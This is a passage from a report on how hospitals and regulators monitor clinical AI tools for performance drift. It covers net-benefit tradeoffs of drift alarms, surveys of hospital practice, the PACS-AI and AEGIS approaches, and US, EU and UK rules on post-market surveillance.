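| Per 10,000 patients | Sensitivity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 170 | 150 |
| False alarms | 980 | 980 |
| Net benefit if w = 1/19 | 118 | 98 |
| Net benefit if w = 1/6 | 7 | −13 |

The weaker model is still clearly worth using if follow-up is a cheap blood test (w = 1/19). But if follow-up is an invasive procedure (w = 1/6), the same loss of sensitivity makes the model worse than flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

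### When switching off a tool does more harm

This comparison counts every case the tool flags as a benefit of the tool, although doctors would have found some of them without it. To decide whether to withdraw a tool, a hospital needs to compare it with what its doctors would do unaided. The next table shows how many patients per 10,000 would be harmed by delays if, as before, one delay in five causes harm, and if doctors act on every correct flag. It excludes harm from false alarms.

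| How well doctors find cases | Tool with sensitivity 0.85 | Tool with sensitivity 0.75 | Tool switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, with or without the tool | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 95%, with or without the tool | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% without the tool, but only 20% of the cases it misses | 4.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the first two rows, switching off the weakened tool would add 7.5 times as much harm as the loss of sensitivity did. In the third row, the doctors trust the tool about as much as the least experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment. With that much trust, a tool with a sensitivity of 0.75 no longer helps, because the cases it finds only offset those that doctors miss by relying on it.

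The cost of a mistaken response should also determine how sensitive a drift alarm is. A response to an alarm is worthwhile if:

probability that the model has failed × harm the response would then prevent > probability that it hasn't failed × harm the response would then cause

If each monitoring window lasts a month and the model fails once in four years, the lower of the two alarm limits in the *KAISEN* simulation would cause about four more false alarms over that time than the higher limit. With the higher limit, the failing model would assess about 1,600 more patients before the alarm went off. At a prevalence of 2% and a sensitivity of 0.75 instead of 0.85, the model would miss about three more cases among these patients. If doctors caught 70% of those cases, 0.2 more patients would be harmed.

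If the hospital reviews 100 records after each alarm, the four additional false alarms would add about 100 hours of work, and the lower limit may well be worthwhile. If it switches the tool off for a month after each alarm, the shutdowns caused by those false alarms would harm about five patients, roughly 25 times as many as the earlier warning would protect.

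## What hospitals and regulators do in practice

An alarm helps patients only if someone receives it, finds out what it means and has the authority to act. Many hospitals do not seem to have decided who that should be. US, EU and UK rules leave most of the details to manufacturers and hospitals.

### How many hospitals check accuracy

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals therefore used models without reporting a local accuracy check.

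Hospitals that belonged to a health system, had high operating margins or developed their own models were more likely to check their AI tools. A single test before launch presumably counts as a check, so probably fewer hospitals keep monitoring their tools than report checking them.

In slides on their monitoring proposal, Dolin and colleagues state that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan, citing "a recent review". The source is probably *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which covered 692 devices authorised up to 2023 and found that 9.0% of the FDA's public approval documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A manufacturer can monitor a device without such a study, or describe its plans only in confidential files, so the 9% figure does not measure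 how many tools are monitored.

### A job without an owner

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025). Ten worked in clinical informatics, which deals with hospital data systems, and the rest were clinicians, computer scientists and specialists in law or ethics. Nearly all knew that models can get worse when patients, equipment or medical practice change. Most could describe a failure, but in nearly every case someone had discovered it by chance or through an improvised check. In one hospital, a laboratory data system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the numbers made no sense.

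The checks hospitals described varied widely. One large academic centre had gone from no monitoring five years earlier to checking its models once a year. Another compared a tool's performance with the published figures at some point after launch. A third used drift alarms, and its informatics specialist said predictions always drift, partly with the season and the day of the week. That team set thresholds to allow for normal variation and tried retraining when a model crossed them, although retraining can make a model worse if treatment has changed the outcomes it learns from.

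When Owens and colleagues asked who should be responsible, interviewees tended to name someone else. A machine learning researcher did not think it was a researcher's role. Others thought that IT departments were too busy maintaining old systems and that doctors lacked the time and expertise. One compared relying on doctors to leaving only the goalkeeper on a soccer field. Another pointed out that a nurse might see a tool fail for a patient from a small minority, and a colleague might see the same failure months later, without anyone connecting the two.

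Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals also have a reason not to look for failures, because they are not always liable for harm they never knew about. The interviews show that some insiders believe hospitals put speed ahead of monitoring, but interviews can't establish why any particular hospital failed to monitor. The researchers found participants through academic websites, personal contacts and referrals, so the results don't show how common the problem is. All the participants did some academic research, and smaller hospitals without research staff may well do less monitoring.

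One interviewee proposed copying the rules for hospital laboratories. In the US, each certified laboratory has a named director who is responsible for validating tests locally, even those the FDA has approved. The director can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. A similar role for AI would settle who receives an alarm, but the hospital would still have to choose what to measure and would need permanent systems for measuring it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that when hospital AI relies on temporary project equipment, keeping it running depends on informal negotiation.

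### Methods that hospitals have tried

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 publications on monitoring methods, found in searches up to November 2023. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the method in patient care.

Direct measures of performance, such as sensitivity and PPV, appeared in 32 publications, and signals of a possible change in performance appeared in 16. The signals included the weekly average of predicted risks, the number of alerts, and the share of requests for which a model had enough data to produce an output. The last is easy to track and could quickly reveal a broken data connection.

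Andersen and colleagues found only one official guideline with specific methods. It seemed to be written for hospitals with unrestricted access to labels, so it gave no advice for those without it. Most methods designed specifically for clinical AI had each appeared in only one publication, without confirmation by another team. Only one publication reported using a method in practice to monitor fairness between patient groups.

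### Monitoring built into deployment

PACS-AI is an open-source platform that runs imaging models inside a hospital and shows the results in the viewer where doctors read scans. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes installations at six Canadian institutions. Two use it for current patients, and the other four mainly analyse old images.

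Before doctors see a model's results, the model runs silently on current patients. The platform then logs every input, output and model version, so staff can look for drift without waiting for diagnoses. It also records when a model did not run and why. Over about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 analyses failed because the examination lacked the type of image the model needed. Without such a record, a doctor could mistake a missing result for a normal one.

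Each model comes with ten benchmark examinations, and a new site has to reproduce the developers' predictions on them. The team added this check after finding that different versions of a software library processed images differently. The check requires no new labels and can reveal a faulty installation, but it can't detect a change in the patient population.

Doctors can also rate each result. In Montreal, they submitted 638 ratings over 13 weeks, of which 498 were positive. The 140 negative ratings included 41 for missed findings that mattered clinically and 33 for disagreement about a measurement. If the approval rate falls below a set limit, the model is reviewed.

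The 78% approval rate comes from ratings of only 14.9% of about 4,280 reports, so the rate for all reports could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. Kadoury and colleagues say that doctors look at flagged and disputed cases more often than others. A doctor may also approve a wrong answer, particularly if the doctor and the model missed the same finding. Ratings are therefore a proxy for accuracy rather than an estimate of it, but a specific complaint can lead staff straight to an error.

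If the platform detects that the performance gap between patient groups exceeds a limit, the hospital tests the model silently again. If the problem remains, the hospital returns to an earlier version. Kadoury and colleagues describe no case in which this happened, and they did not measure patient outcomes.

### Rules in the United States

Under the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer describes in advance what it may change in its model, how it will test the new version and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes within the plan's limits without another application. The agency first issued the final guidance in December 2024 and published the current version in August 2025.

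The guidance is not binding, and a hospital with a plan still needs a way to detect when its patients have changed. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update, how far performance may fall or how to test for drift.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices in use (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from a group of US hospitals, publish the results on public dashboards and test selected devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, the first full set of results will not be ready before spring 2028.

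ECRI's announcement doesn't define "performance". If the dashboards show sensitivity and PPV, the hospitals will have to supply confirmed diagnoses. Alert rates, or how often doctors override a tool, would be available much sooner but would be weaker evidence of accuracy.

ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also covers AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Such reports can reveal sudden faults but, like the FDA's incident database, are less useful for detecting gradual declines in performance.

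### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has applied since May 2021. Article 83 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Article 88 requires them to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents. Such increases could in principle reveal a gradual decline that no single case would show, but only if someone recognises and reports the individual incidents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that the regulation is binding but the official guidance explaining it is not.

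The EU AI Act adds a duty for manufacturers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data after sale (Article 72). This duty is not yet in force for medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had delayed the high-risk duties by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act also allows manufacturers to plan some changes in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues say that the EU has no full equivalent of the FDA's change plans.

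The UK regulator has so far mainly offered advice on drift. The working group it hosted recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact (reported by Rotalinti and colleagues, April 2026). Manufacturers would set a warning threshold and a higher threshold for action. A sudden, large change in a tool that decides which patients doctors see first might justify suspending it, while a slow, small change in a screening tool might only need closer monitoring and planned recalibration.

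The group gives no numerical thresholds because these depend on the tool and the harm it could cause. The size of the drift could be measured by the fall in AUROC, which requires labels, or by the number of patients whose care would change because the predictions changed, which doesn't. The group first looks for worse performance, then for changes in patients or measurements, and finally for changes in how doctors define or record the disease. It acknowledges that there is still no reliable way to detect drift when labels are scarce or late.

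| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who monitors | Labels or proxy signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Non-binding guidance | Manufacturer | Left to each plan |
| ECRI programme | Recruiting hospitals | ECRI and participating hospitals | Not yet specified |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Binding | Manufacturer | Left open |
| EU AI Act | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Manufacturer, with some duties for hospitals | Left open |
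| UK working group | Expert advice | Mainly the manufacturer | Both |

### AEGIS: turning signals into decisions

AEGIS is a set of rules that a manufacturer could use to decide whether to release a new version of a model. A separate alarm indicates whether the version already in use is at risk. In the main demonstration, Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly retrained a sepsis model and tested each version on a fixed set of 4,067 labelled patients. They applied these rules in order:

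| Check | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity is below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity is below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the first model's 0.723, or specificity is below 0.60 | Clinical review |
| Drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 | Conditional approval |
| None of the above | Approve |

The drift score comes from Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on 34 inputs. It appears to be the share of inputs that differ significantly from the reference data, since the reported scores of 0.029 and 0.412 match 1/34 and 14/34. The next table shows some of the results.

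| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm for the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Patients from the same hospital | 0.753 | 0.000 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean new data, but a contaminated training set | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with severely distorted inputs | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
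| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted inputs and labels | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

The choice of measure matters. Version 10 missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its AUROC was still 0.912, close to the first model's 0.922.

The approval of version 8 is harder to justify. Its sensitivity was lower than version 7's and more than 0.015 below the first model's, so the second rule should have sent it to clinical review. Instead, an exception linked to the alarm led to its approval. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk to the released model strengthens the case for replacing it, but this argument holds only if the replacement works better on the patients who caused the alarm.

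The rules can't approve, review or reject a version without labels. The drift score can only make an approval conditional or contribute to the alarm. The fixed test set appears to come from the original hospital, so a good result on it doesn't show that a version works for a new population.

In a second demonstration, one version of a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans was rejected because its score on the fixed test set fell from 0.742 to 0.723. Its score on newly added patients was 0.910, compared with 0.892 for the previous version on an earlier batch. If the hospital mostly treats patients like the new ones, the rejected version might be the better choice.

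Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift score on real, unaltered data from two hospitals. At the 0.30 threshold, it raised no false alarms and detected the second hospital in none of the samples of 100 patients, 11% of those with 200 and all of those with 500. The average score rose from 0.15 with 100 patients to 0.54 with 1,000, because larger samples make small differences statistically significant. A threshold of 0.30 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of change, and a hospital would have to set it for a particular sample size.

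The thresholds are only illustrations, and most of the changes to the sepsis data were designed to produce a particular decision. The demonstrations show that the rules can run as intended, but not that they would protect patients. They also don't directly test for concept shift.

### Who can stop a tool

Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, advises hospitals to decide who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management divides this authority into three decisions: overriding a result immediately, suspending the tool across a unit and allowing it back into use. A doctor can ignore a wrong result for one patient but may have no power to switch the tool off for others. Whoever suspends it also needs a plan for how staff will find the cases it would have flagged.

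Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require a hospital to suspend a high-risk AI system, and to inform the supplier and the authorities, if the hospital has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health or safety. The article doesn't specify whether a drift alarm counts as sufficient reason, and suspending a tool after every false alarm could do more harm than good.

Rotalinti and colleagues place the main responsibility for monitoring in the UK on the manufacturer. Regulators usually check that the manufacturer has a suitable process rather than monitoring each tool themselves. But a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has replaced a scanner or opened a new ward, and usually can't see patients' later diagnoses unless the hospital shares them.

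### Local checks and central surveillance

The case for local checks is that the same tool performs differently from one hospital to another. Owens and colleagues cite a review of diagnostic algorithm studies in which 71% used patient data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no data. One interviewee worried about tools that developers watch closely at a large academic centre but not at a small clinic in Idaho: "It's gonna break in the second place and we're not gonna notice."

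Small hospitals have the most difficulty checking a tool's performance. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.75 takes about 113 confirmed cases, whatever the size of the hospital. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital that uses the tool on 5,000 patients a month would collect them in just over a month, while one that uses it on 100 would need nearly five years. Many of the other requirements don't shrink with the number of patients either. Each PACS-AI site, for example, needs its own connection to the hospital's imaging system and access to graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory.

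Central surveillance can spread these costs across many hospitals and combine their cases, so it is much better than local monitoring at finding a fault that affects every copy of a tool. But it can easily miss a failure at one hospital. Suppose ten hospitals each use a tool on 500 patients a month, and sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.75 at only one of them. The combined sensitivity falls to 0.84. At a prevalence of 2%, detecting that drop would take about 10,000 cases, or more than eight years. The affected hospital could detect its own drop in 11 months by checking its own patients. To catch local failures, a central system would have to analyse each hospital separately, and the smallest hospitals would again have too few cases.

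*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes inspecting only devices whose output gives objective grounds for concern. This would cost less than monitoring every device, but gradual failures might not prompt an inspection until someone had already measured them.

A central body could also supply software, common definitions of disease and comparisons with similar hospitals, while each hospital confirmed diagnoses for a small random sample of its patients. The central body would first need to know which devices contain AI. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that a study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database identified 386 products with AI. Only 28 of these were recognisable as AI products from the database alone.

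Money is another obstacle. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026, and that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone funds it. ECRI's announcement does not say whether participating hospitals will be paid. If they have to collect the data at their own expense, the programme may attract mainly large hospitals that can already check their own tools.
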